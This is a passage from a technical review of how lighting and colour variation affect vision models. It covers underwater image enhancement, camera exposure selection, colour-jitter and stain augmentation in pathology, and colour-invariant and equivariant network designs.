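Awad and colleagues also ran their own experiment with nine newer enhancers and the detector YOLO-NAS. They trained the detector separately on the raw version and each enhanced version of two datasets. RUOD has 14,000 varied photographs, while CUPDD has 414 photographs, most of them badly degraded, of water plants in the North American Great Lakes. On RUOD, mAP was 0.62 with raw images and 0.55 to 0.62 with enhanced ones. On CUPDD, it was 0.38 with raw images and 0.22 to 0.37 with enhanced ones.

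No enhancer improved the overall score, but some helped with particular objects. Two of them raised the score for jellyfish from 0.59 to 0.62. Awad and colleagues therefore scored every test image separately and kept whichever of its ten versions, one raw and nine enhanced, scored best. This raised the average score per image from 0.68 to 0.77 on RUOD and from 0.41 to 0.64 on CUPDD.

These gains are an upper limit, because choosing the best version requires knowing the right answers. Some of the gain is luck. An image with only a few objects gets a noisy score, and the best of ten noisy scores is nearly always higher than the first. If ten equally good detectors had scores that varied independently on each image, with a standard deviation of 0.06, the best of the ten would average about 0.09 above the mean. That is as large as the whole gain on RUOD. A fairer comparison would train ten detectors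 on raw images, each from a different random start, and pick the best one for each image.

The examples that Awad and colleagues inspected also suggest a real effect. The images that improved were mostly of low or medium quality, and the enhancers tended to over-process good ones. Similarly, Saleem, Awad and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the influence of image enhancement on underwater object detection* that a small share of the enhanced images caused the overall loss. If so, a robot could enhance only its poor images, but it would need a way to recognise them.

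Awad and colleagues found no consistent relation between existing image quality scores and detection performance. The enhancer TEBCF had some of the highest quality scores but reached an mAP of 0.59 on RUOD, while PCDE produced foggy pictures with low quality scores and reached 0.61.

### Do missing labels hide the benefit?

Missing labels can make a correct detection count as a false alarm, as Awad and colleagues later showed with RUOD-R. In *Underwater Image Enhancement and Object Detection*, Lucas, Awad and colleagues (2025) asked whether the poor results arise because enhanced images reveal more of the unlabelled animals. Annotators who relabelled the RUOD test set with the help of enhanced images added an average of nine labels per image. Precision, the share of detections that are correct, rose by 5 percentage points for YOLO-NAS.

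Five points is more than most of the gaps between raw and enhanced images, so the objection is serious. But the ranking would change only if the new labels helped detectors trained on enhanced images more than those trained on raw ones.

Missing test labels also can't explain why detectors trained on UGAN's pictures overlooked more of the animals that the annotators had labelled, but missing training labels might. If enhancement makes an unlabelled urchin easy to see, the detector learns to treat something that looks like an urchin as background. A conclusive test would relabel both the training and test images, then train detectors on raw and enhanced versions with the same complete labels.

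### Changing the camera settings instead

Enhancement can't repair some kinds of damage that occur when the image is captured. For example, it can't restore clipped highlights, but a shorter exposure can prevent the clipping. A longer exposure can also reduce the noise in a dark scene.

Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, built a system called Lens that chooses camera settings to suit the model and needs no labels or retraining. It photographs the scene several times with different combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, and runs the model on each photograph. It then keeps the photograph with the highest confidence, which is the probability the model gives to its top class. If a classifier gives "vase" 41% in the first photograph, "teapot" 88% in the second and "teapot" 63% in the third, Lens keeps the second photograph and its answer.

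Baek and colleagues made a new dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, to test Lens. Their earlier dataset showed pictures on a glowing screen, which the room lights barely affected. The new subjects gave off no light, so the lamps mattered much more. They photographed 1,000 samples under six lighting conditions, with 27 manual settings and five automatic exposures each, for a total of 192,000 photographs. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

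| Model | Original files | Automatic exposure | Best single setting | Lens | Best setting for each photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 17.6 | 38.2 | 43.3 | 63.1 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment | 87.0 | 36.2 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 80.2 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1 | 33.6 | 57.2 | 55.7 | 75.8 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 45.5 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 87.9 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 62.8 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 92.8 |
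| Average of all 12 models | 90.7 | 34.2 | 58.3 | 59.8 | 77.3 |

Lens raised average accuracy by almost 26 points over automatic exposure. EfficientNet-B3 with Lens beat OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h is about 50 times larger. Some of the photographs Lens chose were so dark or bright that people would struggle to see the details.

Most of that gain came from abandoning automatic exposure. One fixed setting, which Baek and colleagues picked with hindsight for all models and both datasets, did nearly as well as Lens on ImageNet-ES Diverse. The same setting did much worse on the older ImageNet-ES, averaging 73.4% against 85.6% for Lens, because a setting that suits a lit object doesn't necessarily suit a glowing screen. The group had earlier picked the best setting for each model on ImageNet-ES alone, and ResNet-50 then reached 80.1%, slightly above its 78.6% with Lens.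 A fixed camera in steady light may therefore need only a one-off calibration. Lens is more useful where the light or the subject changes and nobody can supply labels.

The last column is too generous a target because it counts a model as right if it classifies any of the 27 photographs correctly. On ImageNet-ES this figure averages 95.4%, higher than the 90.7% that the same models score on the original files. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that Lens can fail when a model is confident but wrong, because it will then choose the photograph that misleads the model most.

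Speed is another limit. Capturing all 27 photographs takes 2.41 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 30 metres. Restricting Lens to the 18 settings that were fastest to capture cut the time to 0.16 seconds, in which the car travels about two metres. On ImageNet-ES Diverse, the restriction lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy from 39.6% to 31.4%, still well above the 19.9% it scored with automatic exposure.

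### Several photographs and a vote

Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, extended the idea to CLIP, the model that matches images with captions. To avoid relying on confidence alone, their method, MVP, compares the model's internal features for each photograph with its features for ordinary ImageNet pictures. At every layer l of the network, it calculates the mean μ and variance σ² of the features. The score for photograph i is:

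S_i = −(1/L) × Σ ( ‖μ_i,l − μ_ref,l‖² + ‖σ²_i,l − σ²_ref,l‖² )

L is the number of layers, and "ref" marks the values for ordinary pictures. A score near zero means the photograph affects the network much as an ordinary picture does. MVP keeps the photographs with the highest scores and makes several digitally altered copies of each. It then discards the copies on which CLIP is least certain and takes a majority vote among the rest.

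| Method | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with automatic exposure | 49.0 | 37.7 |
| Best method that adapts after capture, automatic exposure | 58.2 | 41.7 |
| CLIP with Lens | 82.5 | 61.1 |
| MVP | 87.9 | 67.3 |

MVP scored 87.6% on ImageNet-ES, the same as CLIP on the original files. Part of MVP's advantage over Lens may come from voting over several photographs.

Im and colleagues also tried to imitate different exposures in software. They took seven methods that use altered copies of each image to adapt to it after capture, and added changes of hue, saturation and brightness to those copies. On ImageNet-ES this lowered the accuracy of all seven, in one case from 55.7% to 49.7%, so changing the brightness of a badly exposed file evidently can't replace taking a better photograph.

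MVP needs the scene to stay still while the camera takes its photographs, and Im and colleagues suggest using it for security cameras, inspection and surgery. They tested models on naming the object in a picture, so their results don't show how much a model that answers detailed questions would gain. Both datasets also vary the amount of light and the camera's exposure much more than the light's colour, and changing the shutter speed wouldn't remove an orange cast or the haze of coastal water.

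### When correction pays and when it harms

Correction is most likely to help when the model will not be retrained and the images are far from anything it has learned to handle. In DarkQA, for example, enhancement restored most of the accuracy lost to extreme dimming without noise. Afifi and Brown took a similar approach when they corrected the wrong white balance in test images before classification.

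Correcting the image does more harm than good when the model already handles the conditions well. The same enhancer in DarkQA lowered one model's accuracy on noisy pictures that were less dark, and an enhancer can also reduce a robot policy's success in normal light. The results of Wang and colleagues favour leaving images uncorrected when a detector has been trained on plenty of photographs from the water where it will be used. A developer who wants an enhancer should test it with the model it will be used with, on labelled pictures from both difficult and ordinary conditions, because a picture's improved appearance is a poor guide to the model's accuracy.

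Enhancement is more clearly useful before the model is trained. It helps annotators find animals they would otherwise miss, which improves both the training and test data. Enhanced images can also serve as extra training examples. In *Enhancement as Augmentation*, Saleem, Hromada and colleagues (2026) trained underwater detectors on original images together with copies processed by four enhancers. A detector trained this way can learn from the altered colours and contrast without needing an enhancer when it is used underwater.

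## Does training on altered colours help?

Developers can vary the colours of a model's training images instead of correcting the images it receives in use. A network trained on the same dog in twenty tints, always with the label "dog", is less likely to depend on any one tint. All the extra work happens during training, so the finished model runs as fast as before. Training this way usually improves accuracy under altered colours, but the gains range from slight to very large, and some come with lower accuracy on normal images.

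### How colour jitter works

Colour jitter changes the colours of a training image at random. In the hue-saturation version, the program converts every pixel to hue, saturation and brightness. It adds the same random amount to every hue, which moves the hues round the colour circle, and multiplies all the saturations and brightnesses by random factors. Then it converts the pixels back to red, green and blue. A simpler version adds a random amount to each of the three channels.

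Real lamps and cameras produce different tints, as the grey wall and blue mug from the first section show. The last row of the table gives the stored values for the wall and mug when the camera stays on its daylight setting under an orange lamp. The three rows above it give the values after software changes the correct file. The two channel methods use the amounts that make the wall's values match the last row.

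| Change (red, green, blue) | Grey wall | Blue mug |
|---|---|---|
| None (correct file) | 186, 186, 186 | 83, 144, 242 |
| Hue moved a third of the way round the circle | 186, 186, 186 | 242, 83, 144 |
| An amount added to each channel | 208, 133, 56 | 105, 91, 112 |
| Each channel multiplied by a factor | 208, 133, 56 | 93, 103, 73 |
| Real white-balance mistake | 208, 133, 56 | 124, 110, 112 |

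Shifting the hue turns the mug pink but leaves the wall grey, which is almost the opposite of what a coloured lamp does. Adding to the channels makes the mug slightly purple, and would also turn a black object dark red, although black stays black under any lamp. Multiplying the channels makes the mug a dull green. None of the three reproduces the near-grey mug seen in the real mistake, because the camera applies its colour matrix and tone curve after white balance.

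Colour jitter also adds tints of any hue, while the light in most scenes varies between orange and blue. Afifi and Brown object that it produces green skin and purple grass. Such pictures may still be useful for training, because a network that can recognise purple grass may also recognise orange grass.

### Imitating a camera's mistakes

In 2019, Afifi and Brown set out to produce the tints that a real camera would. They started with 1,797 correctly balanced photographs and ten other versions of each, rendered with five colour-temperature settings and two picture styles. For every pair of correct and altered versions, they fitted a matrix M with three rows and nine columns:

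(new red, new green, new blue) = M × (R, G, B, RG, RB, GB, R², G², B²)

Each new channel is a weighted sum of nine terms, which are the three original channels, their squares and their pairwise products. The first three terms can mix the channels, as a camera's colour matrix does, and the squares and products can approximate the bends in its tone curve. There is no constant term, so black stays black. The 27 weights are fitted to bring the predicted colours as close as possible to the real ones.

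To tint a new picture, the program finds the 25 photographs in the collection with the most similar overall colours and blends their matrices, giving the closest matches the most weight. The program needs only the finished file, so it works on photographs from the web. In one example in Afifi and Brown's *Supplementary Materials for What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, the imitations differed from the camera's own versions by 3.2 to 4.7, on a scale where a difference of about 1 is just visible.

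Afifi and Brown used this method to measure the drop of about ten points, described earlier, for six ImageNet classifiers. They made ten versions of each test photograph and averaged the results. The average probably understates the harm of a strong colour cast, because one of the five settings usually looks about right. Two networks that label every pixel of a scene, for example as road or sky, lost only 2.4 and 2.6 points.

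The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, because retraining on ImageNet with ten versions of every picture would have taken too long. AlexNet was fine-tuned on the original pictures, pictures corrected by white-balance software, or the originals plus altered copies. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, altered | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, altered |
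|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.3 | 79.7 | 76.8 | 52.6 |
| Corrected by software | 93.2 | 81.1 | 75.7 | 54.3 |
| With hue-saturation jitter | 92.3 | 86.4 | 72.2 | 61.3 |
| With channel jitter | 92.2 | 87.2 | 72.3 | 64.5 |
| With imitated camera errors | 92.6 | 88.9 | 73.5 | 67.0 |

Training on the imitated errors gave the best results on altered pictures, 9.2 points better than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 14.4 points better on CIFAR-100. It also lowered accuracy on the originals less than either kind of jitter did, though accuracy on CIFAR-100 still fell by 3.3 points. Colour may matter more for telling similar things apart when there are a hundred classes. The training schedule could also explain part of the loss. Afifi and Brown kept the number of training steps equal, so a network with ten times as many pictures went through its set 30 times instead of 300. But a smaller network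 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 gained a point on the originals.

Realistic tints mattered more for labelling pixels. In altered scenes, the SegNet network labelled 55.7% of pixels correctly after training without augmentation, 58.1% after training with imitated errors, and slightly under 54% after training with either kind of jitter. Jitter did help a little on a stricter score, which measures how well each labelled region overlaps the true one.

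### A fairer test

The same software produced the altered test pictures and the imitated errors in the training set. A network could therefore have learned the software's peculiarities without getting better at handling a real camera's mistakes. The supplementary material supports this worry, since networks trained with jitter were likewise the most robust to jittered pictures. Afifi and Brown admit that the arrangement is "less than optimal".

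They therefore built a second test from 518 raw sensor files showing the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-10. They rendered these with Adobe Camera Raw, which closely reproduces a camera's own processing, and obtained 15,098 test pictures. For the last column of the table, software corrected each picture's white balance before AlexNet classified it.

| Training pictures | Automatic white balance | Wrong white balance | Wrong, then corrected |
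|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 73.4 | 77.2 |
| Corrected by software | 78.4 | 75.7 | 78.4 |
| With hue-saturation jitter | 79.0 | 77.1 | 77.9 |
| With channel jitter | 79.1 | 77.9 | 78.3 |
| With imitated camera errors | 79.9 | 78.8 | 78.7 |

Training on imitated errors still helped most, but the gain shrank from 9.2 points to 5.4. Channel jitter gained 4.5 points, about the same share of the imitated errors' gain as in the first test. The circular test therefore doesn't seem to have favoured imitated errors much over jitter. Using realistic errors instead of jitter added only about one point for AlexNet, and even that is uncertain because there were so few original photographs. It added two points for the smaller network.

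Correcting the test pictures without retraining also helped. It raised the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy from 73.4% to 77.2% and brought the smaller network almost back to its score under automatic white balance. Simple methods such as grey-world worked poorly on finished files, so Afifi and Brown used software that fits a curved correction like the one above. Correcting the test pictures made no further difference once AlexNet had trained on imitated errors.

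### Jitter and robots

Robot policies offer a more current test than AlexNet, which was already old in 2019. In *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of Diffusion Policy, which refines random movements step by step into a plan. Each policy learned one LIBERO task from 50 demonstrations in normal light. The plain version succeeded in 87.3% of attempts in that light. The table shows success rates with the whole image darkened by software and under the varied lighting of LIBERO-Plus.

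| Training | Darkened image | LIBERO-Plus lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44.3 | 40.9 |
| Jitter | 55.1 | 51.3 |
| Planckian jitter (warm to cool tints) | 47.3 | 45.2 |
| DeepAugment | 55.3 | 48.9 |

Under LIBERO-Plus lighting, the plain policy lost 46 points, and training with colour jitter recovered only about 10 of them. Planckian jitter, which uses more realistic tints, helped less than ordinary jitter. LIBERO-Plus also moves shadows and highlights, which tinting the whole image cannot reproduce. DeepAugment raised success on one group of tasks from 48.7% to 58.1% but lowered it on another from 46.1% to 36.6%.

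When Yang and colleagues trained a policy on copies of each image at evenly spaced levels of lightness, success on one group of tasks rose from 28.0% to 57.1%, compared with 50.8% for jitter, but this took about seven times as long as plain training. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* found that a robot that has learned to ignore variation in colour may pick up the wrong block, so varying colour in training needs more care.

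### Stained tissue slides

Hospitals have a similar problem with microscope slides. A laboratory stains a thin slice of tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The shades vary with the dyes, the timing and the scanner, so a model trained on one hospital's slides may do badly on another's.

Each dye absorbs a share of the light, so their effects multiply. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, which Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) use in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*:

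−log(pixel / white) = haematoxylin × its colour + eosin × its colour

Here each dye's colour is a set of three numbers, one per channel. Given both colours, software can calculate how much of each dye a pixel contains. Stain normalisation then recolours the slide using the dye colours of a reference slide, so that all slides look alike. Stain augmentation varies the two dyes at random during training to expose the model to many possible stainings.

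Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, compared the two approaches by training 760 networks across four tasks, including finding tumour cells in lymph nodes and distinguishing types of bowel tissue. All the training slides came from one Dutch hospital, and nearly all the test slides came from other laboratories. The score, AUC, is the chance that a network rates a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives results on three of the nine test sets and the average rank among 38 combinations of methods.

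| Method | Lymph nodes | Bowel | Prostate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only rotated and mirrored copies | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 37.6 |
| Stain augmentation | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| Classical normalisation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 32.8 |
| Normalisation by a neural network | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 23.6 |
| Network normalisation and stain augmentation | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 4.1 |
| Greyscale, with varied brightness and contrast | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 12.2 |

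Without any treatment of colour, the networks did little better than guessing, or worse. Stain augmentation without normalisation ranked first overall and lowered performance by less than 1% on slides from the home hospital. Ordinary hue-saturation jitter worked about as well as the version designed for the two dyes, so realism again made little difference. Normalisation also took between 22 minutes and more than three and a half hours for a large slide.

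Greyscale did surprisingly well, trailing stain augmentation by at most 0.03 on these three test sets. It still ranked below the best colour methods, and Tellez and colleagues call its results mediocre. Most of the information these networks needed was evidently in the shapes and textures of the tissue.

### Current pathology models

Pathology has since moved to foundation models trained on very large collections of unlabelled slides. A hospital usually leaves such a model unchanged and trains only a small classifier on its features. *Benchmarking Pathology Feature Extractors for Whole Slide Image Classification* (2023) tested 14 models this way and found that the choice of model mattered most, with no benefit from stain normalisation or augmentation.

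Normalisation can even do harm. In *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer*, a classical method lowered the AUC of two models, UNI (from 0.761 to 0.688) and CTransPath (from 0.753 to 0.701). One likely reason is that such models were trained on slides in their original colours, so normalised slides differ from their training data. *SemaNorm* (2026) found that conventional normalisation shifts the features even of models that tolerate stain changes well. Normalisation may also remove useful information. In *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025), it made the features less specific to the slide but also, to a smaller degree, to the disease.

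Schoenpflug and colleagues tested how well classifiers tolerate changes in staining without normalisation. They used 306 classifiers that detect a DNA-repair defect in bowel cancer, nearly all built on three recent foundation models, and recoloured slides from 738 patients to match four realistic stainings. The median change in AUC was under 0.6 points for every staining, but the worst single drop was 7.8 points. More accurate classifiers were only slightly more likely to be stable, so a hospital can't pick a robust one by accuracy alone. AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks patients, so a stain that raised every score equally would leave AUC unchanged but could push patients without the defect over the threshold for a positive result.

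Losses were larger on real slides from other hospitals. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour, using 835 slides stained at one London hospital. On 813 slides stained at many hospitals, the average accuracy across tumour types fell from 93.2% to 86.9% with the foundation model TITAN and from 93.9% to 84.2% with UNI-v2. With ResNet50, which had no pretraining on tissue, it fell from 82.1% to 46.6%. The second set came from different patients, so staining may not explain the whole loss.

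Adding 121 of the outside slides to the training set narrowed the gap. The improvement was statistically significant for four of the seven models, including UNI-v2, though three models became slightly less accurate on slides from the home hospital. Several models also did worse when the training slides came from a different scanner, while TITAN and UNI-v2 stayed fairly steady. The tumour-outlining model in *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* was even steadier, as its average overlap with the true outline ranged only from 82.9% to 84.6% across five scanners.

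Researchers can also check whether a model's features group slides by tissue or by hospital. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced a robustness index for this purpose and found that ten models varied widely. In the current version of the index, the researchers look up each image's nearest neighbours among the features and count two kinds:

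index = A / (A + B)

A is the number of neighbours from another hospital with the same tissue class, and B is the number from the same hospital with a different class. An index near 1 means neighbours mostly share a tissue class, and an index near 0 means they mostly share a hospital.

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 with further training. They work for a company and have not disclosed the method, so others cannot check or repeat it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an open method, SPECTRA, that learns from real colour variation instead of simulated tints. Its training data contain images of the same tissue in many combinations of stain and scanner. The model is given a small patch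 from one combination and has to find the same spot among 900 patches from another. Since all 900 share one stain and scanner, only the tissue distinguishes the matching patch from the rest.

The index rose for all seven models, in one case from 0.47 to 0.84. The researchers used the index to decide when to stop training, which makes these gains look somewhat better than they are. AUC on a separate set of 38 classification tasks also rose, by 0.9 to 3.8 points.

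After training on altered colours, scores on one benchmark fell in almost every case, by 5 points on average. The benchmark comes from a public archive in which each hospital code belongs to a single cancer type, so a model can score well by recognising the hospital. The models may have lost that shortcut or real information about the tissue, and the experiments can't show which.

### Adapting during use

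A model can also adjust to new colours after training, without any labels. One method uses the normalisation layers found in many networks. For each feature x, such a layer calculates:

output = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

The mean μ and standard deviation σ usually come from the training images, and γ and β are learned constants. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in daylight, so a value of 12 is one standard deviation above average. At dusk, all values shrink to 60% of their daylight level and the 12 becomes 7.2. If the layer still uses the daylight statistics, 7.2 is 1.4 standard deviations below average. If the network recalculates the statistics from dusk images, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.2, so 7.2 is again one standard deviation above average.

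Recomputing a normalization layer's mean on the new images works when the new light rescales a feature evenly and the images show a similar mix of objects to the training set. If a camera sees mostly trucks at night, the new mean will include features that trucks share, and the layer will subtract part of that signal along with the effect of the darkness. A lamp that lights only half the scene shifts the features in each half differently, so one mean can't correct both.

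Diffusion Policy's normalisation layers recalculate their statistics for every image, but the plain version still lost more than half of its successes under LIBERO-Plus lighting. Filiot and colleagues similarly infer that, for tissue slides, matching statistics at the output would remove only part of the shift between scanners. In one model, features of the same tissue from different scanners formed similarly shaped groups that seemed to differ only in position, as if subtracting an average would align them. But further training improved the matching of patches across scanners inside the network, well before the final features. They based their inference on where this improvement appeared and did not test the correction itself.

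Another option is to show the model several altered copies of each image and combine the results. Yang and colleagues did this with copies at different levels of lightness, which raised the plain policy's success on one group of tasks from 28.0% to 42.1% without retraining, about half the gain from training on such copies. Im and colleagues tried methods of this kind with CLIP and also recovered only part of the accuracy lost to automatic exposure.

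## Can a network be designed to withstand colour shifts?

Training with colour jitter makes a network more likely to tolerate new colours but does not guarantee it. A designer can instead choose the network's operations so that a particular change of light provably has no effect on the output. Some designs discard whatever varies with the light, which usually includes most of the colour. Others keep the colour and make the features change in a known way when it shifts. Both approaches have produced large gains on altered images, but the guarantee covers only the change the designer modelled, and real lighting seldom matches it exactly.

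### An edge measure that cancels brightness

Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, wanted a network that works at night after training only on daytime pictures. They started from a model of reflection. The light that reaches the camera from point x at wavelength λ is:

E(λ, x) = e(λ, x) × [(1 − ρ(x))² × R(λ, x) + ρ(x)]

Here e is the light source, R is the colour of the material, and ρ is the share of light that bounces off a shiny surface without taking on its colour. For a matte surface, ρ is 0. If the light is also white and equally strong everywhere, e is a single number, and the equation simplifies to E = e × R.

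An edge is a place where E changes from one point to the next. If E_x is the rate of change across the image, then E_x = e × R_x, and dividing by E gives:

E_x / E = (e × R_x) / (e × R) = R_x / R

The light cancels, and only the material is left. The same division works for edges in colour. Lengyel and colleagues estimate one brightness value and two colour values from the camera's channels:

- E = 0.06 × red + 0.63 × green + 0.27 × blue
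- E_λ = 0.30 × red + 0.04 × green − 0.35 × blue
- E_λλ = 0.34 × red − 0.60 × green + 0.17 × blue

To compute their measure W, they divide the horizontal change in each of these by E, square the results, add them to the matching vertical terms and take the square root. The table illustrates the effect with the grey wall and blue mug from the first section, treated as neighbouring pixels, with the change between them divided by their average brightness.

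| Light | Edge strength before division | W |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.138 | 0.37 |
| White, a tenth as bright | 0.014 | 0.37 |
| Orange lamp | 0.093 | 0.48 |

W stays the same when the light dims but changes under the orange lamp, because its derivation assumed white light. Another of their measures, N, cancels both the brightness and the colour of the light, but it responds only to differences in colour, so it misses the edge between a pale grey surface and a dark grey one.

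To turn W into a layer of a network, Lengyel and colleagues calculate it with smoothing filters of width σ. A narrow filter keeps fine detail but also noise, and a wide one removes both. The network learns the width during training, along with its other weights. The layer, which they call CIConv, then outputs:

(log(W² + ε) − mean) / standard deviation

The small constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The mean and standard deviation come from the same image. The result is a single edge map, which replaces the red, green and blue channels as the input to an ordinary network.

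### From day to night

Lengyel and colleagues first tested the layer on rendered objects under lamps of different strengths and colours. An ordinary ResNet-18 lost accuracy quickly as the lighting moved away from the training conditions. Of their five edge measures, W kept accuracy the most stable. They then trained on real daytime photographs and tested on night-time ones. One test used CODaN, their collection of day and night photographs of ten kinds of object. The other tests were labelling every pixel of a street scene and recognising a place from an earlier photograph.

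| Test | Score | Ordinary network | With the edge layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODaN, day | accuracy (%) | 80.4 | 81.5 |
| CODaN, night | accuracy (%) | 48.3 | 59.7 |
| Nighttime Driving | overlap (%) | 34.1 | 41.6 |
| Dark Zurich | overlap (%) | 30.6 | 34.5 |
| Tokyo 24/7, places | mAP | 85.0 | 88.3 |

On CODaN, the layer recovered about a third of the accuracy lost at night without reducing daytime accuracy. It also worked well alongside colour jitter, which both networks in the table's CODaN rows used. Without jitter, the ordinary network scored 36.0% at night and the network with the edge layer scored 53.6%. Just normalising the brightness of each picture brought no gain, so the improvement must come from the edge measure itself.

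In a later comparison, training on suitably darkened pictures helped more than the edge layer did. *Similarity Min-Max* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains one network to darken daytime pictures in the way that changes a classifier's features most, then trains the classifier to give each dark picture features similar to those of the original. This raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CODaN's night pictures from 53.3% to 65.9%, compared with 60.3% for the edge layer. Replacing the darkening network with a plain gamma curve still gave 64.0%, although Luo and colleagues tuned the curve over several trials and reported the best score. Six image enhancers, which brighten the test pictures instead, reached only 56.7% to 58.7%.

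### What the edge layer loses

Dividing by brightness amplifies noise in low light. The dim pixel in the low-light example collected 10 electrons with noise of about 4.4, so two neighbouring pixels on a uniform wall typically differ by about 6. Dividing that difference by 10 gives a false edge of about 0.6, which is stronger than the real edge between the wall and the mug. Smoothing suppresses these false edges, but it also erases small objects.

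*Self-Aligned Concave Curve* (2022) found that the edge layer did well on CODaN but scored only 4.4 at detecting faces in the dark. Zero-DCE, an enhancer that brightens each pixel along a curve chosen by a small network, scored 41.3. Faces in a dark street scene are often small, so an edge map smooth enough to remove the noise may also remove the faces.

The layer also discards most of the colour information. Lengyel and colleagues tried to restore it by giving the network the original channels as well as the edge map, but this lowered performance. They suggest that a future network should learn to combine the two.

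More recent work lets the network learn its own invariant measures. In *You Only Look Around*, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2024) also assume matte surfaces, but compare neighbouring pixels and colour channels at the same time. In a simple case from the first section, the logarithm of green divided by red differs by 0.41 between the wall and the mug, whichever lamp lights them. Hong and colleagues restrict a set of filters to such comparisons and train them together with a detector. They report significant improvements in low light and promising results in well-lit and overexposed scenes.

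### Rotating filters in hue

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. If a flower moves ten pixels to the right, the filter's response moves by the same amount. The network is equivariant to position, so it does not have to learn the flower separately for every part of the picture.

*Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) extended this idea to hue. Its layer applies each filter several times, each time with its weights rotated further round the colour circle. With three copies, 120° apart, each rotation moves the red weight to green, the green weight to blue and the blue weight to red.

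Suppose a filter has a weight of 1 for red and −0.5 for green and blue. A red pixel of (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) produces 0.6 from the original filter and −0.3 from each of the other two copies. A hue shift of 120° turns the pixel green, (0.2, 0.8, 0.2), and the responses become −0.3, 0.6 and −0.3. The same three numbers have moved along by one place. This works because rotating the pixel has the same effect as rotating the filter the other way. If H is the rotation, then:

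(H × pixel) · filter = pixel · (H⁻¹ × filter)

Later layers keep the copies in order, so the features still contain information about which colour was present. Taking the largest response across the copies discards that information and makes everything after it invariant to the shift. The designer can do this early in the network, late or not at all.

Keeping colour information can help, as in a test where networks had to identify both a digit and its colour, and some combinations were rare in the training set. The equivariant network reached 91.4%, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary one, because it could apply what it learned from a common red 4 to a rare blue 4. An ordinary network given greyscale images scored 24.2%, since the images lacked the colours it had to identify. In another test, where colour carried little information about the digit, discarding colour worked better.

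Lengyel and colleagues also tested networks on ordinary photographs, averaging accuracy over hue shifts around the full colour circle. The equivariant network in the table uses rotated filters only in its first two stages. The Flowers set has 102 kinds of flower.

| Network | Flowers, original | Flowers, shifted | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, shifted | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, shifted |
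|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 13.4 | 71.3 | 47.0 | 69.7 | 54.7 |
| Edge layer (W) | 68.7 | 59.0 | 38.8 | 37.1 | 65.8 | 64.6 |
| Equivariant | 68.4 | 33.3 | 72.2 | 62.1 | 70.0 | 62.3 |
| Ordinary with jitter | 68.8 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 67.1 |
| Equivariant with jitter | 71.7 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 71.3 | 69.4 | 68.7 |

The equivariant design more than doubled accuracy on colour-shifted flowers without reducing accuracy on the originals. But colour jitter alone did better on all three shifted sets, and combining it with the equivariant layers added only two or three points. With three copies, the design matches shifts of 0° and ±120° exactly, and its accuracy on flowers peaked at those angles and fell between them, whereas jitter covered all angles. More copies improve robustness but leave less capacity for everything else in a network of fixed size.

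The edge layer's results varied even more. It withstood hue shifts well, but its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures was 32 points below the ordinary network's. Those pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so an edge map may contain too little information to classify them.

These results show that a network can share what it learns across colours. They are much weaker evidence of how well it would perform under orange light, because a hue shift is a poor imitation of a coloured lamp.

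### Changing the image instead of the filters

Rotations other than 120° can also produce invalid colours. Turning pure red, (1, 0, 0), by 60° in this way gives (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), but an image cannot contain a negative amount of blue. Software has to move the value to the nearest valid colour, so the rotated filters no longer match the shifted image exactly.

Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024), in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, avoid this by converting the input image to hue, saturation and lightness, then making copies with shifted hues. Hue is an angle, so adding 60° and wrapping round at 360° always gives a valid colour. With four copies, this reduced the mismatch between the expected and actual features more than a thousandfold. On rendered shapes whose hues had all shifted, an ordinary network made errors on 51% of pictures and the new design made none. The earlier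 filter-rotating network, also with four copies, made errors on only 0.6%, so the mismatch had little effect on accuracy in this test.

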